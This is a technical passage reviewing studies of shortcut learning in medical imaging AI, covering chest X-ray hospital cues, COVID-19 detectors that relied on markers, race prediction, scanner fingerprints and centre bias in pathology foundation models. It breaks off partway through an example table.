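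That figure somewhat overstates how widely the clues are spread, because each region in the last layer of a deep network also receives information from the surrounding parts of the image. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by cutting up the X-rays before feeding them to the network. They used four public collections, from the NIH, Stanford, a Boston hospital and a hospital in Spain. A network given only a square of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of the image identified the right collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It distinguished the Boston and Stanford images from the NIH and Spanish ones 99.6% of the time.

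Removing the markers therefore doesn't stop a network from identifying the hospital. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 X-rays from each of the same four collections, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the top corners. Their best network still identified the source with an F1 score of 99.3% (the measure used in the digit experiments). It scored 99.0% when they erased everything except the heart and lungs. They then shuffled all the pixels of the cropped images, which destroys every shape and leaves only the mix of brightness values. The score was still 62.5%. They concluded that brightness and fine texture carry most of the signal. Public collections also differ in how their publishers processed the files, so part of the signal may come from that processing rather than the hospital's scanners. Dack and Dai gave all the images the same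 size and file format, but this can't undo earlier processing.

### From recognising the hospital to relying on it

Zech and colleagues never established which cue their pneumonia network used. The network that recognised hospitals so well was trained separately for that task, and the heat maps of the metal tokens came from it. Nobody covered the tokens to check whether the pneumonia scores changed. The experiment with engineered rates is good evidence that the pneumonia network learned to use some difference between the hospitals, but this could be the token, the brightness of the image or a mixture of many small clues.

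Compton and colleagues directly examined networks trained to detect disease. A probe could tell the four hospitals apart almost perfectly from any of these networks' representations, even when the network had trained on data from only one hospital. Probes for the disease on the same representations were right only 70–80% of the time. The networks therefore encode the hospital, and the team then looked for signs that they also rely on it.

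They compared accuracy on sick and healthy patients at each of two hospitals. If hospital A has a high rate of some disease and hospital B a low one, a network that uses the hospital as a shortcut will do better on A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, and worse on A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. Reading the lungs better shouldn't lower accuracy in any of these four groups.

For each of nine labels and every pairing of the four hospitals, the team trained networks on one hospital's data, then on data from both. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, even though the tests always included patients from both hospitals. Of those 47 settings, 37 showed the pattern expected from the shortcut. For most diseases, the drop was larger when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one.

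Pneumonia detection rarely improved and often got much worse, whereas detection of an enlarged heart nearly always improved. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so information about the hospital helps a network less. The pneumonia networks performed poorly in any case, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16%.

One remedy is to equalise the disease rates before training by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. This helped in 45 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data had made the network worse, but only 33 of the resulting networks did better than one trained on a single hospital's data. Where the second hospital's data had been useful, equalising the rates made the network worse in 26 of 61 settings, probably because it reduced the amount of training data. Even with equal rates, a network's predictions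 may depend on which hospital an image came from, since the hospital can still affect how the network interprets the rest of the image.

### The size of the gap in recent studies

Recent networks lose less performance when they move between hospitals. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, trained five networks on 153,255 X-rays from the Boston hospital and tested them on NIH and Stanford patients. For comparison, they trained the same designs on NIH data and on Stanford data. Both networks in each comparison were tested on the same patients, so a gap between them couldn't come from one group of patients being harder to diagnose.

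Networks trained in Boston had lower AUCs than networks trained locally, averaged over seven labels including pneumonia. The difference was 0.009 to 0.015 at the NIH and 0.023 to 0.027 at Stanford. The best design scored 0.783 at the NIH when trained in Boston and 0.793 when trained locally.

In 2018, the network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.033 below the local one on NIH patients, and the network trained at the NIH scored 0.107 below the local one on Mount Sinai patients. The newer networks' more detailed images explain little of the improvement, because the gaps were about the same when the team shrank the X-rays to the size used in 2018. Better networks and more training data may have helped narrow the gaps. So may averaging over several findings, some of them easier than pneumonia, and using the same software to label the Boston and Stanford images.

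*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives a much bleaker estimate. One of its networks had an average AUC of 0.879 in Boston and 0.501 at Stanford, which is no better than chance. That would mean it could no longer recognise even fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. All five of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' Boston networks scored about 0.80 at Stanford, so the drop probably has more to do with how Rafferty and Rajan set up their experiment than with the hospitals.

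To check the labels, two radiologists each looked at 20 X-rays labelled as pneumonia from Boston and 20 from Stanford. One radiologist agreed with 45% of the Boston labels and the other with 40%. For the Stanford labels, the figures were 35% and 15%. The sample is small and pneumonia is hard to judge from a single image, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC mean little if so many of the labels are doubtful.

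A network can also score lower at a new hospital without having learned the wrong features. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a model that was tested at each of five hospitals after being developed on data from the other four. At four of the five, it did worse than in internal testing. When the researchers compared only patients similar to those in the development data, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of those four hospitals, so it had mostly reflected a different mix of patients. A clear gap remained at the fourth.

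But a small fall in AUC can hide a larger problem. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system for reading chest X-rays whose mean AUC was 0.994 where it was developed and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals across the country. For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, the AUC across those hospitals was 0.983, yet the system missed a third of the 118 atelectasis cases. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even if a new hospital's images get lower scores overall and many sick patients fall below the alarm threshold.

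## COVID-19 detectors and the limits of external testing

In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues pooled, the hospital was a strong but imperfect clue to pneumonia, because both large hospitals had patients with and without it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers of X-ray detectors seldom had images of people with and without COVID-19 from the same source. Many combined images of COVID-19 patients from the internet with older X-rays of people who couldn't have had the disease.

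*Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024) describes two of the most cited COVID-19 detectors. One had a reported accuracy of 98.8% and used 127 COVID-19 images; the other, COVID-Net, had a reported accuracy of 93.3% and used 358. The paper also cites a review of 37 papers, 29 of which reported no external test. The same review found 16 publications that used children's X-rays for comparison, so a network could have done well by telling children from adults.

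DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical COVID-19 detector and audited it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, in 2021.

### When the source gives away the label

The researchers assembled two datasets. They built the first in the same way as the datasets used for the published detectors. For the second, they looked for positive and negative X-rays with similar origins. Both groups of X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain and were published by a single research team.

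| Dataset | COVID-19 positive | COVID-19 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Internet–NIH | 408 X-rays of 262 patients, from figures in scientific papers and other online sources | 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at the NIH Clinical Center |
| Valencia | 1,596 X-rays of 1,015 patients at several hospitals | 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients at one hospital |

In the internet–NIH dataset, any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis. For example, most of the positive images were cropped figures from papers, and some had arrows drawn on them. A network that recognised only the source would rank every positive X-ray above every negative one and get an AUC of 1 on an internal test. In the pneumonia data, ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86.

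The usual remedies don't work when one source has only sick patients and the other has none. Developers can't equalise the sources' disease rates by discarding healthy patients. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network trained to remove the source from its representation would have to discard the diagnosis too, because the two are the same variable in such data.

The detector was a DenseNet-121, the design Zech and colleagues had used for pneumonia. It did very well on new X-rays from the internet–NIH dataset, but it lost about half of its predictive performance on the Valencia dataset. If performance is measured as AUC above the chance level of 0.5, losing half would reduce a perfect AUC of 1 to 0.75.

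Networks trained on the Valencia data also did well on test images from the same dataset and badly on the other dataset. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in data from a single region, but the negative images all came from one hospital and the positive images from several, and the two groups of images dated from different periods.

Other COVID-19 detectors showed similar drops in performance on new data. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports that the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63 on an unseen source, and *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall from 0.99 to 0.64. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) found the same problem with CT scans, where three models had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.99 on their own datasets but close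 to 0.5 on others.

COVID-19 detectors probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. COVID-Net reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

### Other explanations for the drop

DeGrave and colleagues tested three explanations that don't involve shortcuts. Earlier research suggested that large, flexible networks are especially prone to learning accidental patterns, so the team tried AlexNet, an older and simpler image network, and a logistic regression that could only weigh 1,024 fixed features from a network trained on everyday photographs. The gap was no smaller with either.

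They had also trained the detector to report 14 other findings alongside COVID-19, as some earlier developers had done. Training it on COVID-19 alone didn't help.

The most serious alternative explanation was that the task itself had changed. Doctors who publish an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient probably choose one in which the disease is visible. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal-looking X-ray. Even a detector that had learned the real signs of COVID-19 would miss such patients. But the gap in performance remained when the team counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

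Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tested more directly, rather than by elimination, whether networks recognise the source of an X-ray instead of disease. They used X-rays from Valencia and from COVIDx, a public collection that COVID-Net's developers compiled from several sources. They trained networks on COVIDx positives and Valencia negatives, then tested them on Valencia positives and COVIDx negatives. A network that recognises disease should still perform well after this swap, but one that recognises the source should do worse than guessing.

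One of the networks, VGG19, found 94% of the positives in an internal test, with almost no false alarms. After the swap, it found 5%, and only 10% of its alarms were correct. This test had 300 positive and 300 negative X-rays, so VGG19 flagged roughly 15 sick patients and 135 healthy ones. The other three networks trained on this combination found between 4% and 8% of the positives.

An ordinary external test is easier for such a network than the swap, which makes the clues it learned point to the wrong answer. X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital may contain none of those clues, and the network then scores near chance.

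### From heat maps to edited X-rays

To find out which differences the detector used, DeGrave and colleagues began with heat maps. They made these by blending reference X-rays step by step into the patient's and tracking how the detector's output changed. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely check for COVID-19. In one positive X-ray, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, and in another the only highlighted region was the diaphragm.

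If a saliency map highlights the diaphragm, the network may be responding to the patient's posture or to haze at the bottom of the lungs, and the map can't show which.

The team next used CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate one kind of image into another. One network, *G*, changes negative X-rays to look positive, and another, *F*, does the reverse. Two further networks learn to distinguish the translations from real X-rays, while *G* and *F* learn to produce translations that those networks classify as real. With that goal alone, *G* could produce any realistic positive X-ray, even one unrelated to the patient's original. Training therefore also penalises the difference between a negative X-ray *x* and *F*(*G*(*x*)), the same X-ray translated to positive and back. This encourages *G* to keep the patient's anatomy and change only what distinguishes the two groups.

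The translations made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

CycleGAN learned from the datasets without access to the detector, so these changes show what a network could use to separate the groups. The detector reliably switched its diagnosis when the team gave it the translated X-rays, so the translations must have changed features it relied on. But each translation altered the lungs, markers and borders together, so the switch doesn't show which of these mattered.

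Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand, changing one thing at a time. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive ones. Any edit disturbs an image, so for comparison they made 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size.

The table shows the change in the detector's score, which the detector converts to a probability (*s* in the ward example). The last two columns are calculated from the published score changes and p-values.

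| Edit | Change in score | Odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the marker from the negative one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the marker from the positive one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative X-ray move to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

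If the detector had given the patient with the negative X-ray a 0.1% chance of COVID-19, the new marker would raise that to 99.9%.

The pneumonia study lacked this evidence. Everything else in the image stayed the same, and random patches rarely had as large an effect, so the detector relied on the markers and on the position of the shoulders. But the numbers describe individual X-rays and don't measure how much of the detector's overall accuracy came from either shortcut.

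### Contrast and sharpness

Dhont and colleagues found that hiding the markers isn't enough. They blacked out everything outside the lungs before training and testing. Networks trained on COVIDx did about as well internally as before, but still did much worse on the Valencia data. The researchers attribute this to differences in overall brightness, contrast or noise that remained after they had processed all the images in the same way. The size and outline of the lungs also remained visible, so posture could still have provided a clue.

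Haynes and colleagues did the opposite and covered the lungs. A network that can still separate the classes must be using something other than the disease. Networks first trained on everyday photographs relied more on the areas outside the lungs than networks first trained on other chest X-rays, and their performance dropped more on new data.

Ong Ly and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each X-ray, as Dack and Dai did. A network trained on shuffled X-rays still detected COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.80 internally, but only 0.53 on shuffled X-rays from another source. To forecast external performance without external data, they subtract the shuffled network's advantage over chance from the ordinary network's internal AUC. For the COVID-19 detector, the forecast was 0.68 and the actual external AUC was 0.64. But the forecast can be less accurate than the internal AUC. A network trained on Stanford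 X-rays to detect other findings had an internal AUC of 0.79 and a forecast of 0.72, but scored 0.77 and 0.76 on two external datasets.

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a way to test a dataset for particular shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Contrast and sharpness can serve as shortcuts because they depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's image processing. Developers can't simply remove these differences, because signs of disease also appear as differences in contrast.

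The team built a "detective" for contrast from 46,894 normal X-rays from Boston. They divided the X-rays at random into two halves, changed the contrast of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because all the X-rays were normal, the network could learn only the difference in contrast. The team built a sharpness detective in the same way.

The researchers then ran two tests of each shortcut detector on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals and the same months, so the researchers expected no contrast or sharpness shortcut. The first test checked that the detector wasn't responding to the disease, so it had to be unable to separate positives from negatives. The AUCs for five network designs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. In the second test, the researchers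 added the shortcut to either the positives or the negatives, and the detector had to find it. The AUC was 1.00 when they changed the positives and 0.00 when they changed the negatives. Both are perfect separation, since an AUC of 0 means that every negative scored higher than every positive.

The certified detectives gave these AUCs on four COVID-19 datasets:

| Dataset | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
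| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Valencia region, 11 hospitals | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, a large American collection | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Only the result for COVIDx is clearly outside the range from the test without a shortcut. The Valencia dataset differs from the one DeGrave and colleagues assembled because both its negatives and its positives date from the pandemic.

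The detectives' findings matched how diagnostic networks performed. A network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 in internal testing but 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. A network trained on the Henry Ford X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 in internal testing and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three datasets.

Still, a detective can show that a dataset offers a shortcut, but not that a network uses it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether changing an X-ray's contrast changed the COVIDx network's diagnosis. Contrast and sharpness probably weren't the network's only shortcuts, because neither detective could separate the COVIDx classes perfectly. A dataset that passes may also contain a shortcut that nobody has built a detective for.

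Every hospital in the Henry Ford data supplied both positive and negative X-rays, as DeGrave and Janizek recommended in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Detectors trained on these data have lower but more believable scores. The one in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.82 on Henry Ford patients and the same three external datasets. At a fixed threshold, it found between 45% and 52% of the COVID-19 cases. Radiologists also missed many cases in a report mentioned by Haynes and colleagues, finding 64% from X-rays alone.

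### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

A steady external score doesn't prove that a detector uses the right evidence. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts carry over from one hospital to another. The difference in patient positioning between positives and negatives appeared in both of their datasets. Networks they trained on one dataset to recognise a patient's sex and the projection (the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest) also worked well on the other. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports that networks could predict age, sex and body mass index from a single X-ray with AUCs of at least 0.90.

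Projection is a plausible shortcut because staff usually X-ray patients from the front if they are too ill to stand, and from behind otherwise. Suppose that at every hospital, 70% of COVID-19 patients and 30% of other patients are X-rayed from the front. If we pair each COVID-19 patient with each other patient, a network that recognises only the projection ranks 49% of pairs correctly (0.7 × 0.7) and ties on 42%. Ties count as half, so its AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. It would get the same score at every hospital, so an external test would show no gap. Its AUC would drop to 0.5 if the testers compared only patients with the same projection, but they would have to suspect projection first.

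DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their detector's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared when they tested the detector on the other dataset, and they reasoned that shortcuts that also worked on that dataset accounted for part of the rest. They didn't measure how large that part was.

Dhont and colleagues had similar doubts about networks that performed about as well on external data as on internal data. They trained four networks on Valencia X-rays, with both classes from the same group of hospitals. The networks found 59% to 71% of positives in internal tests and 57% to 72% on COVIDx, yet their heat maps rarely highlighted the lungs. When the researchers blacked out everything outside the lungs and retrained the networks, the results changed little. The lungs therefore contained enough information for that level of performance,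 but the original networks may have reached it using information from outside the lungs.

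## Cues that people cannot see: knee X-rays and pathology slides

The COVID-19 detector that DeGrave and colleagues audited relied on side markers and the position of the shoulders, which anyone can see once a heat map highlights them. Networks can also use differences that people can't see even when they know what to look for, and an auditor can't mask those.

In a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection funded by the NIH. The networks did better than guessing, although nothing in a knee shows whether someone avoids either one. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper on how people talk about AI, describes the accuracy for refried beans as "moderate" and the accompanying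 heat maps as spurious.

The researchers traced the predictions to confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and the markers used at each clinical site, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Equipment and markers can indirectly predict whether a patient avoids beans, because they differ between sites and so do eating habits. Suppose two sites have equal numbers of patients, and 80% avoid beans at one and 50% at the other. A network that recognises only the site then gets an AUC of 0.66.

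Removing the known confounders barely helped. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the team prevented a network from learning one confounder, it learned another that it had not used before. This is to be expected, because the network can still lower its training loss by using any remaining difference that predicts the label.

The bean experiment can't show how often diagnostic networks use shortcuts, because a diagnostic network can also learn real signs of disease, whereas a knee X-ray contains no real signs of whether someone eats beans. The experiment is more relevant to researchers who use networks to discover new links between images and health. If a network can predict bean eating from a knee X-ray, its success at predicting something more plausible is weak evidence that the image contains real signs of it.

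### Race in chest X-rays

In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists can't do. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.97 to 0.99. It was still 0.96 to 0.98 when the researchers tested each network on the two collections it hadn't been trained on, so quirks of a single hospital can't explain the result. Networks could also predict race from CT scans and from X-rays of the neck and hand.

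The team first checked whether the networks were using some known difference between groups of patients:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnostic labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these two alone, for mammograms | 0.61 |
| Bone density | Dim the brightest parts of chest X-rays and train a new network | 0.94–0.96 |

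The researchers then looked for the part of the image that contained the cue. Filtering an X-ray can remove either the fine texture or the broad shapes. Networks trained on images without fine texture did well until the images were visibly blurred. Networks trained on fine texture alone did well even when the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the images were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance.

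The researchers also couldn't locate the cue by masking parts of the image. They divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks with one square blacked out. The AUC for identifying white patients was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. When they kept only one square, it ranged from 0.60 for the bottom centre to 0.88 for the top centre.

Most of these tests trained new networks on the altered images, so they show that what remained in the image was enough to predict race, but not which part the original network had used. The researchers also covered the regions highlighted by the original network's heat maps and tested that network on the covered X-rays. Its AUC fell slightly but stayed above 0.86. The information seems to be spread across the image, like the clues that identify the hospital in a chest X-ray.

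### From recognising race to relying on it

A network trained to predict race might learn something that a diagnostic network would not. Banerjee and colleagues therefore took a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze all its layers except the last, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The resulting network identified Asian, Black and white patients with AUCs of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.84.

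They inferred that diagnostic networks are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions. The experiment supports only the claim that networks learn these cues, because the new last layer is just a probe. A diagnosis may depend very little on a property that a probe can detect, as Kim and colleagues found for patients' sex.

Auditors can't test for reliance on race by editing the image, because nobody knows how to change the race cue without ruining the X-ray. But researchers can change how strongly a cue predicts the label in the training data and compare the resulting networks. To do this, they need to know which images have the cue, but not what it looks like.

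In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained two networks of different designs on breast MRI scans. In one training set, every image with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every image without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. People can't tell the two kinds of image apart by eye. The networks were 99% accurate on validation images with the same pattern, but only 52% and 55% accurate on test images without it.

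Accuracy fell much less when the researchers used ethnicity as the cue, for example with all the tumour images from white patients and all the others from Asian patients. The same two network designs were 72% and 71% accurate on the test images, compared with 77% and 79% when trained on a small random sample without this pattern. Both cues predicted the training labels perfectly, so the networks probably relied less on ethnicity because it was harder to detect in these scans. The samples also differed in size, which might explain part of the gap.

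### Two machines of the same model

This problem can arise even when hospitals buy the same scanner. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, in which tissue absorbs pulses of laser light and gives off sound, and a computer turns the sound into an image. They examined four machines of the same model and found that each had its own pattern of noise, laser energy or faulty sensors.

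The main experiments used calf images from two of the machines, showing 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs. The team corrected the images by filling in data for broken sensors, reducing noise and aligning the depth of the skin. A network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0. With only a square of 3 by 3 millimetres, the network reached an AUC of 0.98 if it had images at several wavelengths of light, and 0.74 if it had only one.

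Detecting the disease was harder, with an AUC of about 0.77. The researchers trained classifiers on datasets with different correlations between machine and disease. In a balanced dataset, a correlation of 0.5 means that three-quarters of the people scanned on one machine are ill, compared with a quarter on the other. A classifier trained at that correlation did well only on test data where the correlation was at least as strong and in the same direction.

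The share of healthy people whom this classifier correctly cleared differed by 50 percentage points between the two machines. The share of people with the disease whom it detected differed by 31 points, though the confidence interval just reached zero. Bias was already noticeable when the correlation between machine and disease was 0.25. When the correlation was perfect, the classifiers' predictions depended only on the machine.

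When the training data contained no correlation, the two differences shrank to 7 and 13 points, and neither was clearly different from zero. The early and middle layers of these fairer classifiers still encoded which machine had produced the image. Cleaning the images had not removed the machine's traces, but with balanced data the classifiers no longer benefited from using them.

Heat maps were useful in this case. As the correlation increased, the highlighted areas moved from the middle of the tissue towards places that cannot show signs of disease, such as the space above the skin. With a perfect correlation, they formed an arc that matched a known noise pattern. But Bender and colleagues had already mapped each machine's noise, and they averaged the heat maps over the whole test set.

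The two machines were different versions of the model, which may explain some of the differences between them.

### Why pretraining doesn't remove the hospital

Developers of medical AI increasingly start from a foundation model instead of training a network from scratch. In pathology, such a model learns from millions of images of sliced and stained tissue, usually without diagnostic labels. The trained model converts an image of any small patch of tissue into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the patch. Developers then train a small classifier to make a particular diagnosis from the embeddings.

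Shortcuts can still arise with this kind of training, even though the data are large and varied and a model trained without labels can't learn that one hospital has more cancer than another. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training methods are designed to capture any differences between images. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, so the model encodes the hospital, and a classifier trained on its embeddings can learn to rely on it. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut encoded in a pretrained model can spread to many tasks.

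de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten public models encode the hospital. They used 2,000 patches from five kinds of cancer and five medical centres. The models included Phikon, UNI, Virchow and H-optimus-0, and newer versions of some of these.

For every model, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the centre more accurately than the type of cancer. With Phikon-v2, its accuracy was 99.3% for the centre and 83% for the cancer. With Virchow2, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6%. Some patches may not contain enough information to identify the cancer, so 100% accuracy on cancer type may be impossible.

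To compare the two influences, de Jong and colleagues defined a robustness index. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and counted how many had the same type of cancer and how many came from the same centre. The index is the total cancer count over all patches divided by the total centre count. A score above 1 means that whether a model places patches close together depends more on the type of cancer than on the centre.

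Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h each scored 0.93, and UNI scored 0.88. Newer versions did not always score higher, as Phikon scored 0.84 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

The index understates large imbalances, because neighbours that share both the cancer and the centre count in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose 25 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both, 5 share only the cancer and 15 share only the centre. The index is then 30/40, or 0.75, though neighbours that share only the centre outnumber those that share only the cancer by three to one. A model that placed patches at random would score about 1, because 21% of all pairs of patches in this dataset share a cancer type and 21% share a centre.

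Kömen and colleagues revised the index for a larger benchmark, PathoROB, first circulated in 2025. The new version ignores neighbours that match on both biological class and medical centre. It gives the share of the remaining matches that are biological, so 0.5 means the two kinds of match are equally common. In the example above, the index would be 5/20, or 0.25. The benchmark has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes.

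All 20 models tested fell short. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. Larger and more varied training sets seem to help, as does training on images together with written reports. But the correct hospital could still be identified from the models' embeddings 88% to 98% of the time, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work.

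### Which patches are at risk

An average over a whole dataset can hide patches for which the hospital matters more than the tissue. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, also found that the revised index leaves out many patches. In a set of 20,400 patches labelled as tumour or normal, a patch's few nearest neighbours often all came from the same hospital and had the same kind of tissue as the patch itself, in which case the patch adds nothing to the index. Only 10% to 46% of the patches contributed, depending on the model, so the scores of two models could be based on different patches.

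Their alternative scores each patch by comparing its average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue from another centre with its average distance to the five nearest patches with different tissue from the same centre. The score lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if the patches with the same tissue are closer.

The table combines the original robustness index with the results from Grisi and colleagues for the six models that appear in both studies. Columns after the first set of scores refer to the tumour dataset.

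| Model | Original index | Tissue identified | Centre identified | Median patch score | Patches scoring zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 95.5% | 100% | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |

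The two studies used different images and different measures but ranked the models in the same order, apart from a tie. Accuracy on the tissue itself is a much weaker guide to robustness. Tumours could be recognised with about 97% accuracy from the embeddings of either CONCH or Hibou-L, yet CONCH had a median patch score of 0.20 and Hibou-L had the worst of all the models, −0.44. Even the best models had some patches for which the medical centre mattered more than the tissue.

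For comparison, the researchers included DINOv2-B, a model trained on everyday photographs. Its median score was 0.05, higher than 11 of the 20 pathology models. But it was the worst at recognising tumours, at 91.9%, so the higher score is no reason to prefer it. The comparison does suggest that specialised training can teach a model more about laboratories as well as tissue.

### From embeddings to wrong diagnoses

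When a classifier labels a patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, the centre affects its answers because it helps determine which patches are near. de Jong and colleagues looked at patches that such a classifier had misclassified and at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong answer. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these wrong-voting neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

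Other classifiers could give the centre no weight, so the researchers checked logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the embedding. It was wrong more often on the patches that the voting classifier got wrong because of the centre than on other patches. This suggests that the centre caused errors in both classifiers, although some patches may be hard for any classifier.

BIFOLD describes an example from Kömen and colleagues' work in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue. When Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on embeddings, models with higher median patch scores lost less performance to shortcuts.

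Developers can try to remove the hospital's influence by standardising stain colours or by adjusting the embeddings so that different centres look alike. Kömen and colleagues found that these methods reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the influence completely after training, because centres treat different patients and a centre's signature may overlap with real biological differences. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) instead mask the sparse features that distinguish one scanner from another.

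Further training of the foundation model itself looks more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that additional training raised the average revised index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks. Developers now use PathoROB to promote new models, including Atlas 2 from Aignostics, whose researchers helped create the benchmark. A high score shows that a model handles the differences between these 34 centres well, but another laboratory may differ in other ways.

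### Comparing heat maps without interpreting them

Researchers using the pathology measures need to know each patch's medical centre and its type of tissue or cancer, but they don't have to see how the centres' images differ. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to heat maps. Its method, OSCAR, computes whether the model under audit highlights the same regions as a network trained to detect the suspected shortcut, so nobody has to recognise what those regions show.

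Suppose an auditor suspects that a network for detecting fluid around the lungs uses the patient's sex. OSCAR compares three networks:

- the network under audit
- a baseline trained to detect the same disease, using data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women
- a network trained to predict sex

The method produces heat maps from all three networks for the same test images and divides each image into regions. In every heat map, it ranks the regions from most to least important, then takes each region's median rank over all the images. Here is an invented example with five regions:

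| Region | Baseline | Network under audit | Sex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the lungs | 1 | 1 | 4 |
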